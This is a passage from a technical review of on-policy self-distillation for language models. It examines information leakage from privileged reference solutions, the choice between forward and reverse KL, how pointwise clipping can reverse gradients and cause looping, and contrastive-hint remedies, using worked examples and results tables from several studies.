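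In the derivative problem from *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, for example, the answer 14 follows from the question, and a better student would find it unaided. But the question doesn't determine whether the reference solution opens with "First" or "We". Both the answer and the opening word count toward the mutual information because the student lacks them, even though the training is meant to teach the student to compute 14 and learning to guess the opening word is useless.

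The practical difficulty is therefore generalization. Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained for 300 steps with 32 answers per step on sets of 10,000 problems, which is less than one pass through the data. Memorizing solutions helps little when problems rarely repeat. A correction on one problem has to help with the next, which has a different solution that the student also lacks. Privileged information is less of a problem if the student can reconstruct it. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of self-distillation, cites a robotics method in which the student learns to regenerate the privileged information from its own history.

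### Information leakage

Yang and colleagues use their decomposition to explain a failure they saw when training Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that reads images and text, with OPSD. The model began to cite a reference solution that was not in its prompt. In one answer about average prices, it assumed a sample of nine values because the imaginary reference used nine, then treated its own calculation as suspect because the result supposedly did not match the reference. Such mentions became more frequent over 100 training steps. Validation accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell.

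The researchers explain this by splitting the gradient for a single example into two parts. One part pulls the student towards the average teacher T̄. The other is the deviation caused by the particular reference. This deviation averages to zero but does not shrink as the student learns. Early on, the pull towards T̄ dominates and accuracy rises. Later the deviations dominate, and the researchers argue that these deviations accumulate in the weights as spurious associations between questions and references. They call this accumulation information leakage.

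The KL measurements fit the first half of this account. The divergence fell steadily with a separate teacher that had no privileged context, but with OPSD it dropped for a few steps and then stayed near its initial level, as expected if most of the loss were irreducible. The plateau may have another cause, because in the paper's main experiments the teacher copies the student's weights every ten steps, and a teacher that changes with its student can by itself keep the divergence from falling.

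The second half is less well supported. Every method that trains on samples has gradient noise that averages to zero, and larger batches or smaller steps reduce its effect. The paper does not prove that this particular noise accumulates as leakage. Its variance formula also omits the interactions between tokens. These terms can be negative, so the result is not always the lower bound that the appendix claims. For example, if the student puts nearly all its probability on one token while the references shift probability between two rare ones, the formula gives about twice the true variance of the logit gradient.

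The decomposition suggests a simpler explanation for the phantom references. A teacher with a solution in its prompt may well write "the reference solution", whatever that solution contains. If every teacher gives the phrase a 5% chance at some position, T̄ and the best possible student do too. Any other probability adds to the part of the loss that training removes, so a student would learn the phrase by matching the average teacher well, even without accumulated noise.

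Yang and colleagues also tried restricting the target to a single token. Leakage rose in every version, and was worst when the target was the teacher's most likely token and mildest when it was the student's. This pattern is compatible with either explanation, because training on the teacher's most likely token transfers the teacher's tendencies most directly. Their remedy, RLSD, uses the outcome reward to determine whether each token's probability goes up or down, and uses the teacher only to scale the change. They argue that no schedule for updating the teacher's weights would remove leakage as long as the student still matches the teacher's distribution.

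*DAPD* (2026) measures a form of leakage it calls privilege illusion, where a student behaves as though it had the missing information. Across five sizes of Qwen3, OPSD raised the number of wrong claims from 13 to 37 per 10,000 answers, while average accuracy fell from 59.6% to 53.2%. That drop is more than 600 answers per 10,000, so the 24 extra wrong claims can't explain much of it, though less visible forms of the same problem might.

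*CEPO* (Heakl, Shaker and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell on smaller image-and-text models after 50 steps of training on geometry problems. Qwen3-VL-2B's average over five benchmarks fell from 39.7% to 35.0% with OPSD and 35.7% with SDPO. The 4-billion-parameter version's average fell from 58.4% to 56.2% with OPSD and 55.8% with SDPO. The researchers take this as confirmation of leakage. But GRPO, which uses no privileged context, also lowered the larger model's average, to 57.4%, so a drop below the untrained model is not enough to establish leakage as the cause. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, reported a benchmark average for OPSD one point above the untrained model's.

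### A better teacher can lower the student's reward

The argument so far concerns a student that cannot reach its teacher. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, show that a student can also lose reward on the way towards a teacher it could match. Their proof treats each complete answer as one option and considers a small natural-gradient step, which measures the size of an update by how far it moves the model's probabilities rather than its weights. For reverse KL, a step of size η changes the probability of answer *y* at the rate

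$$\frac{dS(y)}{d\eta} = -S(y)\left[\log\frac{S(y)}{T(y)} - D_{KL}(S\,\|\,T)\right].$$

Multiplying by the reward r(y) and adding up over answers gives the change in expected reward J:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\eta} = -\text{Cov}_{y\sim S}\left(r(y),\,\log\frac{S(y)}{T(y)}\right).$$

Reward rises only if the answers that the student overuses, compared with the teacher, tend to be bad ones. The teacher's higher average reward doesn't ensure this. The paper's counterexample has an excellent answer with reward 1, a mediocre one with reward 0.5 and a bad one with reward 0. The last three rows below give rates of change per unit of step size:

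| | Excellent | Mediocre | Bad | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.275 |
| Teacher | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.325 |
| Reverse KL | +0.128 | −0.643 | +0.515 | −0.194 |
| Jensen–Shannon (β = ½) | +0.035 | −0.103 | +0.068 | −0.017 |
| Forward KL | +0.250 | −0.400 | +0.150 | +0.050 |

The student writes the mediocre answer nine times as often as the teacher. Reverse KL corrects this excess first, and most of the probability it removes goes to the bad answer, which the student already writes half the time. The excellent answer gains little because the student rarely writes it.

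The loss of reward in this example is temporary. With a fixed teacher and only these three options, the student eventually matches the teacher and its reward of 0.325 under any of the divergences, given enough training. But the example shows that not every step towards a better teacher improves the student, which matters for training runs that stop early or keep changing the teacher.

### Forward cross-entropy and DistIL

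Agrawal and colleagues propose DistIL, a variant of the imitation-learning algorithm DAgger. In DAgger, an expert advises on the situations the learner itself reaches. DistIL minimizes the forward cross-entropy −Σ T(v) log S(v) along the student's rollouts. A natural-gradient step on this objective moves the student towards the teacher, changing each token's probability at the rate T(v) − S(v). The expected reward J then changes at the rate J(T) − J(S), which is positive whenever the teacher is better.

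At a fixed prefix, cross-entropy and forward KL differ only by the teacher's entropy, which does not depend on the student, so they have the same gradient. The guarantee therefore covers forward KL too. The paper's conclusion about the whole family of divergences is too strong. The revised OPSD recipe, which uses forward KL, has the same local property before clipping.

The guarantee also depends on using the natural gradient. An ordinary gradient step on the three logits under forward KL initially lowers the expected reward, at a rate of about 0.052, because it changes likely answers more than unlikely ones. Training in practice uses approximations that could behave more like either case.

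A more serious problem can arise when the student matches the teacher token by token rather than over whole answers. Suppose a student succeeds 60% of the time when it works a problem out and 10% of the time when it answers at once. It answers at once in 20% of its rollouts, so it succeeds 50% of the time overall. The teacher, which has the answer in its prompt, succeeds 95% of the time either way and answers at once 80% of the time. A student that copied this preference without acquiring the answer would succeed only 20% of the time. The preference is good only for a model that has the teacher's information, but minimizing forward KL trains the student to copy it anyway. The proof avoids this problem because it fixes the distribution of prefixes and assumes the student can represent the teacher's policy.

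DistIL also restores a part of the gradient that OPSD and SDPO drop, which accounts for later disagreement between student and teacher. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) showed that the update without this part is not the gradient of any objective, and that adding a reward for low loss at the next step fixes this. DistIL averages the later cross-entropy over the remaining tokens to avoid a length-related bias. Because cross-entropy includes the teacher's entropy, the averaged term steers the student away from prefixes after which the teacher is uncertain, even where student and teacher agree.

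Agrawal and colleagues support the extra term with a two-step example in which the shortened gradient ends at a reward of 1/3 and the complete one at 2/5. The complete gradient does better because it avoids a first move that leads to disagreement, and the reward is on one of the other moves. If the reward were on the avoided move, the complete gradient would end at 1/5. The example shows that the two gradients can lead to different policies, and which is better depends on the reward.

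The experiments are more encouraging. In an ablation on materials science questions, DistIL outperformed a version without the later-disagreement term and was less erratic. The same kind of term did not help in SDPO or in the toy test by Fu and colleagues. Dividing by the remaining length may partly explain the difference.

Five hours of DistIL training brought Qwen3-8B to 76.1% across four sciences, compared with 73.0% for SDPO, and Olmo3-7B to 71.9%, compared with 68.8%. On LiveCodeBench v6, DistIL solved 48.2% of problems and SDPO 46.7%. The researchers also trained models on 738 extremely difficult mathematics problems, many of which Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 512 attempts. The models learned nothing from these problems with GRPO. DistIL's average over five benchmarks was higher than OPSD's by about 1.4 points with the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.6 points with the 8-billion-parameter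 model. OPSD used forward KL in that comparison, so the choice of divergence explains little of the difference.

### Shared instructions and individual solutions

If the privileged context is the same for every question, as with a system prompt, the reference never varies and the mutual information is zero. The student can in principle learn everything the context adds. *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation* reports that OPSD works in such cases. OPSD trained a system prompt's behaviour into a model with no loss of accuracy, and on two tests of character and emotional style it learned faster than GRPO and PPO, another standard reinforcement learning method, with the same number of samples. OPSD failed when the context was a separate answer for each mathematics problem. The paper advises using self-distillation for shared rules and avoiding it for individual answers.

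That rule is too strict to fit all the results, because the gains that Zhao and colleagues reported for OPSD came from individual solutions. The results may be compatible if different solutions affect the teacher in some of the same ways. Any worked solution may make the teacher more methodical or lead it to follow a certain notation, and these effects remain in the average teacher. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) explicitly separates these shared effects from knowledge of the specific problem.

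### Does the student learn from the reference?

Shrestha and Tessier tested this by giving the teacher the wrong solution, or none. Qwen3 models can answer directly or in a thinking mode, in which they write long reasoning first. The student always answered directly, while the frozen teacher used either mode. These are average scores in percent for Qwen3-8B, after training on mathematics or on science:

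| Teacher's mode | Reference in the teacher's prompt | Four mathematics tests | MATH-500 and three science tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 35.6 | 52.8 |
| Direct | Correct solution | 59.5 | 53.3 |
| Direct | Solution to another problem | 67.6 | 53.7 |
| Thinking | Correct solution | 59.4 | 60.7 |
| Thinking | None | 60.3 | 60.8 |

With the thinking teacher, removing the reference made almost no difference. With the direct teacher, a solution to a different problem worked better than the correct one in mathematics, and also on all three competition tests with the 4-billion and 1.7-billion-parameter models. Comparing the teacher modes is less reliable, because the two groups also differed in clipping, answer lengths and evaluation settings. Each condition had only one training run.

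The success of mismatched solutions is hard to explain if mutual information is the main source of harm. The student can't predict which unrelated solution the teacher will have, so that solution's particular effect on the teacher is noise to the student. The student can still learn the average effect of having some worked solution in the prompt, and in these runs that was enough. The correct solution may even add harmful pressure towards shortcuts that only an informed model can take, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

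With a thinking teacher, the correct reference improved scores on all three competition tests at 4 billion parameters and on two of them at 1.7 billion. On all three science tests, however, the smallest model did better without it.

Shrestha and Tessier also looked for the reference's influence in the student's probabilities. With N for the thinking teacher's probabilities without a reference, the teacher's signal splits into two parts:

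$$\log T - \log S = (\log T - \log N) + (\log N - \log S).$$

One part of the teacher's signal comes from the reference and the other from thinking mode. The student's predictions moved more in the direction of thinking mode. But when the researchers rebuilt both directions with text from unrelated problems, they matched the student's change about as well. In mathematics, the two original directions together accounted for 94% of the squared change in the student's log-probabilities, and the rebuilt ones for 96%. Similarity between the student's change and the teacher's signal is therefore poor evidence of what the student learned from it.

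Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, made a closer comparison and repeated the runs for the main conditions. They wrote six versions of the privileged context for each problem, all with the same answer, ranging from the bare answer (13 tokens on average) to a complete reasoning trace (4,916 tokens). A teacher in thinking mode scored direct answers from the student, Qwen3-1.7B, which they then tested in thinking mode. After 100 steps, the student's accuracy had risen by 1.8 points with no reference, 1.7 with a wrong answer, 2.4 with either the bare answer or the full trace, and 3.1 with a polished solution. The polished solution's 1.3-point advantage over no reference is not statistically significant after correcting for the six comparisons.

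The gains were largest on problems that the untrained model never solved in four direct attempts but solved 62% of the time in thinking mode. Training seems to have helped the model use abilities it already had. Zhang and colleagues note that the original OPSD setup also paired a thinking teacher with a student that answered directly, so some of its reported gains may have the same source.

In SmolLM3-3B, a model from a different family, training with the full trace scored 2.0 points higher than training with no reference after 50 steps. By step 100, every version scored below the untrained model, although the one with the full trace had dropped the least.

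The content of the context seems to matter more in agent tasks, where a model acts over several turns with tools, than in competition mathematics. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) finds that the amount of information in the context was the best predictor of successful self-distillation. Contexts that listed the correct tool calls with their arguments often worked best, including in every result on a travel-planning benchmark. A large KL divergence between student and teacher did not necessarily mean a worse result. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares 16 kinds of context on three agent benchmarks and finds that the gains depend on the context's content, format and source, and on the student model. Content could matter more in agent tasks because a correct tool call contains facts about what to do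 next that a general habit of careful reasoning may not supply.

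## Feedback concentrated on style words, and clipping

Putting the solution in the teacher's prompt changes the teacher's style as well as its accuracy. A model working on a problem without the answer tries things and checks them, so it writes words such as "maybe", "wait" and "alternatively". When the same model is given the solution, it has much less to search for. Pan and colleagues describe its text as shorter and more assertive, with fewer hedges and more probability on formatting and connecting words. They call this change privilege-induced style drift.

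Suppose the student has just written 6·2 + 2 = 14 in the derivative problem. The student might now give "Wait", the start of a check, a probability of 0.30, while the teacher gives it 0.03. The token advantage of "Wait" is then log(0.03/0.30) = −2.3. One token earlier, both models had put nearly all their probability on "14", say 0.98 for the student and 0.999 for the teacher, so the advantage there is only 0.02. The solution could hardly change the probability of "14" because the arithmetic left only one plausible continuation, but it shifts probability among the many ways to continue after the result.

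The reference solution also has its own style, which the teacher may copy. In *Robust Reasoning via Dynamic Token Selection for Distribution-Aligned Self-Distillation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Llama3.2-3B-Instruct write solutions to competition problems with the reference in its prompt. They measured how unlikely the text was under the same model without the reference. Very unlikely segments made up 11.9% of the text on the easiest problems and 30.5% on the hardest. Some of the unlikely tokens corrected the model's reasoning, and others only imitated the reference.

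Imitating the reference and correcting a mistake can be hard to separate. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to count the vertical asymptotes of the graph of 2/(x² + x − 6). Without the reference, the model incorrectly treated the numerator as zero at x = 2 and answered one instead of two. With the reference, it copied a sentence stating that the numerator is never zero. The researchers label this as imitation, but the copied sentence also rules out the mistake.

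### Measurements on mathematics and code

Pan and colleagues sorted the tokens of mathematics answers into task tokens (digits, operators, mathematical symbols and commands) and style tokens (line breaks, punctuation, connectives, hedges and common function words), and left out the rest. For each answer, they averaged the absolute value of the token advantage over each group. The mean was 0.263 for style tokens and 0.083 for task tokens, and the per-answer averages for the two groups barely overlapped. At these means, the solution changes a style token's probability by a factor of about 1.30 and a task token's by about 1.09.

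Zhao and colleagues compared the full distributions instead. They measured the forward KL at each position for 10 problems, with thinking mode on or off for the student and the teacher:

| Student's mode | Teacher's mode | Qwen3-1.7B, style | Qwen3-1.7B, math | Qwen3-4B, style | Qwen3-4B, math | Qwen3-8B, style | Qwen3-8B, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Direct | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
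| Thinking | Direct | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Thinking | Thinking | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Direct | Thinking | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.06 |

The divergence on style tokens was 5 to 13 times as large as on mathematical tokens. OPSD uses the pairing in the last row because it gives the strongest signal on mathematical tokens. That pairing also gives the strongest signal on style tokens, as expected, since thinking mode has a different writing style.

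These figures depend on fairly rough word lists. Zhao and colleagues count "small" as style and "smaller" as mathematics, and their style list includes "try", "approach" and "method", which can mark a real change of plan. The figures are also averages per token. With the averages from Pan and colleagues, an answer containing three times as many task tokens as style tokens would have roughly equal totals for the two groups. Supporting their claim that the overwhelming majority of the solution's influence falls on style therefore also requires the token counts.

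For code, *Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance* (2026) examines the position in each answer where the student and the self-teacher disagree most. In 45 to 71% of cases, they disagreed there over tokens unrelated to the program's logic, such as comments and documentation. The token at that position was the primary cause of the failure in only 1.1 to 8.9% of cases.

A token outside a program's logic can still affect what the model writes next. When the researchers let the teacher continue from the point of greatest disagreement, it produced a correct program in 13.3% of cases. When they inserted only the teacher's favoured token and let the student continue, the success rate was 9.9%, about three-quarters as high. A comment can commit a model to an approach before any code appears, so feedback on a token classified as style may still be useful. The teacher's low success rate points to a separate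 limit, which is that it often can't rescue the answer even with the extra information.

A comparison of two external teachers suggests that differences in style interfere with learning. Pan and colleagues separately distilled two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models into Qwen3-1.7B-Base. One was a heavily trained instruction model, and the other was a base model with some GRPO training in mathematics, whose style was closer to the student's. The instruction model's predictions differed most from the student's on tokens such as "The", "If", "Thus" and line breaks, while the other teacher's largest differences were mostly on digits, symbols and words such as "subsets". The instruction model averaged 34.9% on three mathematics competition tests, compared with 32.5% for the other teacher, but its student reached only 15.7%, compared with 20.7% for the other student. The teachers differ in more than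 style, so this evidence is not conclusive.

If the teacher's weights follow the student's, the teacher can also pick up a student's habit and then reinforce it through its feedback. *Denser ≠ Better* reports that self-distillation can amplify common formatting artifacts in this way.

### A ceiling for each vocabulary entry

To stop style from dominating, Zhao and colleagues limit how much any single vocabulary entry can add to the loss. Pointwise clipping replaces any term of the forward KL that exceeds a ceiling τ with τ itself:

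$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clip}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_v \min\left(T_t(v)\log\frac{T_t(v)}{S_t(v)},\;\tau\right)$$

If the teacher gives "Therefore" a probability of 0.8 at some position and the student gives it 0.05, that entry adds 0.8 × log(0.8/0.05) = 2.22 to the loss. If the teacher gives "14" a probability of 0.6 at another position and the student gives it 0.4, that entry adds 0.24, about a ninth as much. Clipping each entry at 0.3 reduces the style entry to 0.3 and leaves the mathematical one at 0.24, so the two add similar amounts to the loss.

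The OPSD paper supports clipping with a single comparison on Qwen3-1.7B. Over 100 training steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 collapsed without the ceiling but not with it. In the paper's main results, clipped training raised this model's score from 51.5% to 57.2%. Zhao and colleagues wrote in an earlier revision that clipping prevents collapse. In the conference version, they wrote only that it mitigates collapse, and warned that performance can still collapse after 100 steps. They did not tune the ceiling. *When Clipping Reverses Correction* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that many later studies use a ceiling of 0.05.

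### How the ceiling reverses the gradient

The numbers above describe the size of the loss, but training follows its gradient. An entry above the ceiling adds the constant τ to the loss, so its gradient is zero. Clipping therefore stops the entry from raising its token's probability at all, instead of only weakening its effect.

The other entries at that position still have an effect. Let A be the set of entries at or below the ceiling, and P_A the teacher's total probability for them. Only these entries still depend on the student:

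$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clip},t} = \sum_{v\in A} T(v)\log\frac{T(v)}{S(v)} + \text{constant}$$

Raising the logit of token *k* makes *k* more likely and every other token less likely. The derivative of log S(v) with respect to that logit is 1 − S(k) when *v* is *k*, and −S(k) otherwise. Adding up over A gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{clip},t}}{\partial z_k} = \begin{cases} P_A\,S(k) - T(k) & \text{if } k \text{ is in } A,\\ P_A\,S(k) & \text{if } k \text{ is above the ceiling.}\end{cases}$$

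Without a ceiling, every entry is in A, P_A is 1, and the gradient is the usual S(k) − T(k). With a ceiling, the gradient for an entry above it is always positive, so training lowers the logits of tokens that the student should write more often. Huang and colleagues prove this for any ceiling.

The effect is visible in the two examples if each position has only one alternative token:

| Token | Teacher | Student | Adds to the loss, unclipped | Gradient, no ceiling | Gradient, ceiling 0.3 | Gradient, ceiling 0.05 |
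|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Therefore" | 0.80 | 0.05 | 2.22 | −0.75 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| "Wait" | 0.20 | 0.95 | −0.31 | +0.75 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| "14" | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 | −0.20 | −0.20 | +0.16 |
| "16" | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.16 | +0.20 | +0.20 | −0.16 |

With a ceiling of 0.3, the result is close to what Zhao and colleagues intended. The probability of "14" rises as it should, and the style position has almost no influence, though its small effect is in the wrong direction. With the more common ceiling of 0.05, the entry for "14" also exceeds the ceiling, and training pushes the student towards "16", 80% as strongly as unclipped training would push it towards "14".

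The reversed push is proportional to the student's probability for the token, so it is weak for a token the student almost never writes, such as "Therefore" here, and stronger where the disagreement is moderate. A low ceiling can do more harm to mathematical corrections than to the style corrections it is meant to restrain. Limiting the pull itself would avoid this. For example, scaling the gradient at the first position down from 0.75 to 0.20 would still raise the probability of "Therefore", but more slowly.

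The ceiling also changes which student has the lowest loss. A student that matches its teacher exactly has a loss of zero. If it never writes one particular token, and divides that token's probability among the others in the teacher's proportions, its loss at that position is P_A log P_A + τ, where P_A is the teacher's total probability for the other tokens and τ is the ceiling. With a ceiling of 0.05, this loss is negative, and so lower than that of an exact match, for any token whose teacher probability is between about 5% and 99%. Never writing "14", for example, gives a loss of −0.32.

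Exact agreement between student and teacher is still a local minimum of the clipped loss. Where no entry exceeds the ceiling, clipping doesn't change the gradient, which moves the student towards the teacher. This is probably the case at most positions, which would explain how clipped training can still improve a model.

### Clipped training and endless repetition

Huang and colleagues tested the effect by training Qwen3-4B in four pairs of runs that differed only in whether they used a ceiling of 0.05. The teacher stayed fixed and had a reference solution in its prompt. Each run had 200 updates of 30 answers. The researchers then tested the models in thinking mode, with 12 attempts at each AIME 2025 problem, and counted the answers that ended in a repeating loop. Each cell below gives the clipped run first and the unclipped run second, in percent:

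| Thinking in training (student / teacher) | Accuracy after 25 updates | Accuracy after 200 updates | Answers ending in a loop after 200 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off / on | 66.1 / 62.2 | 54.4 / 57.2 | 19.2 / 0.8 |
| On / off | 59.2 / 4.7 | 2.2 / 0.0 | 40.0 / 1.7 |
| Off / off | 66.4 / 64.7 | 60.0 / 60.8 | 6.1 / 1.1 |
| On / on | 63.6 / 58.1 | 45.8 / 51.7 | 30.3 / 1.1 |

The untrained model scored 64.5%, and 0.6% of its answers contained loops. The accuracy comparison in the second row means little because the unclipped model stopped marking the end of its reasoning, so the scoring program found no answer to grade.

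In the other three pairs, the clipped run was ahead after 25 updates and behind after 200. This may help explain why these results differ from those in the OPSD paper, which trained for only 100 steps and highlighted the best checkpoint. Differences in setup could also matter. OPSD's rollouts stop at 1,024 tokens, while those of Huang and colleagues could reach 8,192 or 18,432, leaving far more room for a loop to form during training. OPSD also trained a small set of added weights at a higher learning rate and compared teacher and student over the full vocabulary, while Huang and colleagues updated all the weights and compared only the teacher's 128 most likely tokens. No experiment has tested these factors separately.

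During training, the clipped runs produced 25 to 450 times as many endless loops as the unclipped ones. Once the student has repeated a phrase, it should learn to give more probability to a token that would break the pattern. The proposed explanation for the loops is that when that token's entry is above the clipping ceiling, the gradient lowers its logit instead. For example, with thinking off for the student and on for the teacher, the student wrote chains of arrows where the teacher favoured a command that starts ordinary text.

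The recorded probabilities fit this account. At the first repetition of a phrase, the clipped students ended up giving the tokens that would break the pattern only 41 to 70% as much total probability as their teachers did. Entries above the ceiling held 71 to 84% of the teachers' probability for those tokens. In the unclipped runs, the students' probabilities stayed close to the teachers'. Huang and colleagues say that these measurements support the mechanism but do not establish it, and each condition had only one run.

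Looping doesn't account for all the damage, because the unclipped runs rarely looped but also finished below the untrained model. Compared with the unclipped run, clipping made individual attempts less reliable but didn't reduce the number of problems the model could solve at least once in 12 attempts.

### Contrasting a correct solution with wrong ones

Pan and colleagues had already objected that clipping doesn't remove the underlying cause, which is the teacher's preference for a more direct manner. The ceiling limits every large entry, whether the disagreement is about style or substance. They trained Qwen3-8B using clipped OPSD with a ceiling of 0.05 and a fixed teacher. During training, the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how spread out they are, rose, and the reward became unstable and dropped sharply. This happened in mathematics and on Knights and Knaves, a set of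 logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. On the puzzles, the model scored 59.0% on average, slightly below its 59.6% before this training.

These runs show that clipping is not enough to keep training stable. There were no unclipped runs for comparison, so it is unclear whether clipping was too weak to prevent the instability or helped cause it. The later results from Huang and colleagues make it credible that clipping contributed.

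The remedy that Pan and colleagues propose estimates the style effect and subtracts it. The idea is that any solution in the prompt, right or wrong, makes the model write more directly. The difference between the two cases should then reflect what the correct solution adds. The procedure has these steps:

1. The model samples eight answers to a question, and a checker sorts them into right and wrong. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the program discards the group.
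2. The program builds one teacher prompt with a correct solution, taken from the dataset or from a successful answer.
3. It builds four more prompts, each with a different kind of hint: a wrong answer to the same question, chosen at random. The template is identical, so the wrong answers also appear under the heading "Reference Solution" and with the label "Correct final answer".
4. The network scores the student's answer once under each prompt.
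5. For each token, the program compares the probability under the correct hint, T_c, with the average probability under the *K* wrong hints, T_w:

$$e_t = \log T_c(y_t) - \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} T_{w,k}(y_t)\right)$$

The student's own probability does not appear, because it would enter both terms and cancel.

In the earlier example, the student gave "Wait" a probability of 0.30. With a correct hint the probability is 0.03, and with wrong hints it might average 0.04. The ordinary advantage is therefore −2.30, while the contrast is log(0.03/0.04) = −0.29. For "16", a token that is wrong, the student's probability of 0.50 might drop to 0.10 with the correct hint and rise to 0.60 with wrong hints that contain the same mistake. Its ordinary advantage is −1.61 and its contrast is −1.79. Using the contrast removes most of the pressure against "Wait" but keeps the pressure against "16".

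The second calculation works only if the wrong hints contain a mistake similar to the one in the answer. There are many ways to get a problem wrong, and a hint with a different error should not make "16" more likely. To test the worst case, Pan and colleagues had a language model pick the least similar wrong hint for each wrong answer. The average contrast over a wrong answer should be negative, but it was positive for 51% of them. Averaging over several wrong hints reduced this to under 8%.

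The program also never uses an answer as a hint when scoring that same answer. If the answer is already in the prompt, the model assigns a probability close to 1 to every token in it, which hides the differences between tokens. For correct answers, this raised the share of tokens with a probability above 0.99999 by roughly 30%.

The contrast considerably narrowed the gap between style and task tokens but did not close it. One likely reason is that the two kinds of hint share a template but contain different solutions. In the main experiments, the correct solution came from the dataset and the wrong ones came from the student, so any difference in style between the dataset and the student would remain after the subtraction.

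The method also assumes that effects common to right and wrong hints are unwanted. Experiments by Shrestha and Tessier cast doubt on this, because a solution to an unrelated problem was enough to improve the student. The method also needs both right and wrong answers, so unlike ordinary OPSD, it can't learn from questions on which every attempt fails.

### Adding the contrast to OPSD

In their own method, RLCSD, Pan and colleagues use the contrast to adjust GRPO's advantages. They also added it to OPSD, which needs a complete target distribution rather than one number per token. The new target combines the teacher's logits with the correct hint, ℓ_c, and with the wrong hint, ℓ_w:

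$$\text{target} = \text{softmax}\left((1+\alpha)\,\ell_c - \alpha\,\ell_w\right)$$

When α is zero, the formula gives the ordinary OPSD teacher. Larger values amplify what distinguishes the correct hint from the wrong one. The formula comes from image generation, where a similar calculation strengthens the influence of a text prompt.

This version does not subtract the style effect from the target. The expression is equal to ℓ_c + α(ℓ_c − ℓ_w), so a shared style effect cancels in the second part but remains at full strength in the first. A separate weight on each position does more to reduce its influence:

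$$w_t = \frac{D_t}{D_t + \kappa}, \qquad D_t = D_{KL}(T_w\,\|\,T_c)$$

If κ were 0.1, a position where the two hints lead to almost the same predictions (a divergence of 0.01) would get a weight of 0.09, while a position with a divergence of 1 would get 0.91. The weight shrinks the whole gradient at a position, so unlike a ceiling on individual entries, it cannot reverse the gradient.

For Qwen3-4B, adding the contrast to OPSD changed the results as follows, in percent:

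| | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Mathematics average | Logic puzzles average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 88.6 | 72.5 | 65.3 | 75.5 | 60.1 |
| OPSD | 89.4 | 73.3 | 65.8 | 76.2 | 61.9 |
| OPSD with contrast | 89.6 | 75.6 | 66.4 | 77.2 | 62.8 |

The one-point gain in mathematics comes mostly from AIME 2024, where the model gained 2.3 points, or about eight more correct answers out of 360. Most of the average gain on the logic puzzles comes from the hardest set, where the model solved three more problems out of 100.

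The difference in stability is more striking. When Qwen3-4B trained on the logic puzzles with ordinary OPSD, its entropy rose steeply and the reward became erratic. With the contrast, entropy stayed bounded and the reward was steady. Pan and colleagues credit the contrast and describe the rest of the optimization as unchanged. However, the loss they give for the new version has no ceiling. If their code also omitted the ceiling, that could account for some of the improvement.

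## Unreliable feedback after mistakes and in long reasoning

Clipping and contrasting change the weight of each correction but not the student's text. If that text contains a mistake, the teacher has to predict what comes after it, and its prediction may be a poor guide even with the correct solution in its prompt. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Refined Distillation*, call this prefix failure, meaning that the prefix contains an error and almost no continuation can reach the right answer without retracting part of it.

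### One wrong derivation

Say the student differentiates 3x² + 2x − 5, forgets to multiply by the exponent, and writes 3x + 2 instead of 6x + 2. It then evaluates this at x = 2 and gets 8 instead of 14. A self-teacher with the correct solution in its prompt might assign these probabilities along the way:

| Student's text so far | Student's next token | Teacher's probability for carrying on | Teacher's probability for breaking off |
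|---|---|---|---|
| f′(x) = 3x + 2. | "So" | "So": 0.60 | "Wait": 0.40 |
| … So f′(2) = 3·2 + 2 = | "8" | "8": 0.90 | "14": 0.10 |
| … = 8. | "The" | "The": 0.70 | "Wait": 0.30 |

The teacher's distribution has two peaks at each position, one from consistency with the text so far and one from the solution in the prompt. The loss trains the student towards both. In the second row, both options are bad because "8" carries the error forward and "14", though the right answer to the problem, makes the equation false.

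Suppose the student gives "So" a probability of 0.98 and "Wait" 0.02 at the first position. Under forward KL, "Wait" adds 1.20 to the loss and "So" adds −0.29, so the disagreement over "Wait" dominates. Under reverse KL, "So" adds 0.48 and "Wait" only −0.06, because reverse KL weights each term by the student's probability. The gradient on the logit of "Wait" is −0.38 for forward KL and −0.07 for reverse KL. Forward KL therefore pushes the student to turn back much harder than reverse KL does, even though the student almost never writes "Wait". Pointwise clipping would cap the large "Wait" term and so remove this push.

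Jiang and colleagues warn that the strong push from forward KL can destabilize training, but the evidence is mixed. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) distilled a separate teacher into a 1.5-billion-parameter student, and training with forward KL collapsed after about 50 steps. But when Jiang and colleagues used forward KL with a self-teacher, the trained model did better than the untrained one, even without clipping.

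A second difficulty is that the feedback doesn't teach the student how to continue a correction. To recover, the student would have to write something like "Wait, the derivative of 3x² is 6x", and learning this would require the teacher's predictions after "Wait". Because the rollout continued with "So" instead, the teacher only scores text that follows "So". It may favour "Wait" again a few tokens later, so the student is repeatedly encouraged to start a correction, from prefixes further and further down the wrong path, but gets no help completing one. Jiang and colleagues accept that this feedback has some use, since a student that writes "Wait" may find the error by itself.

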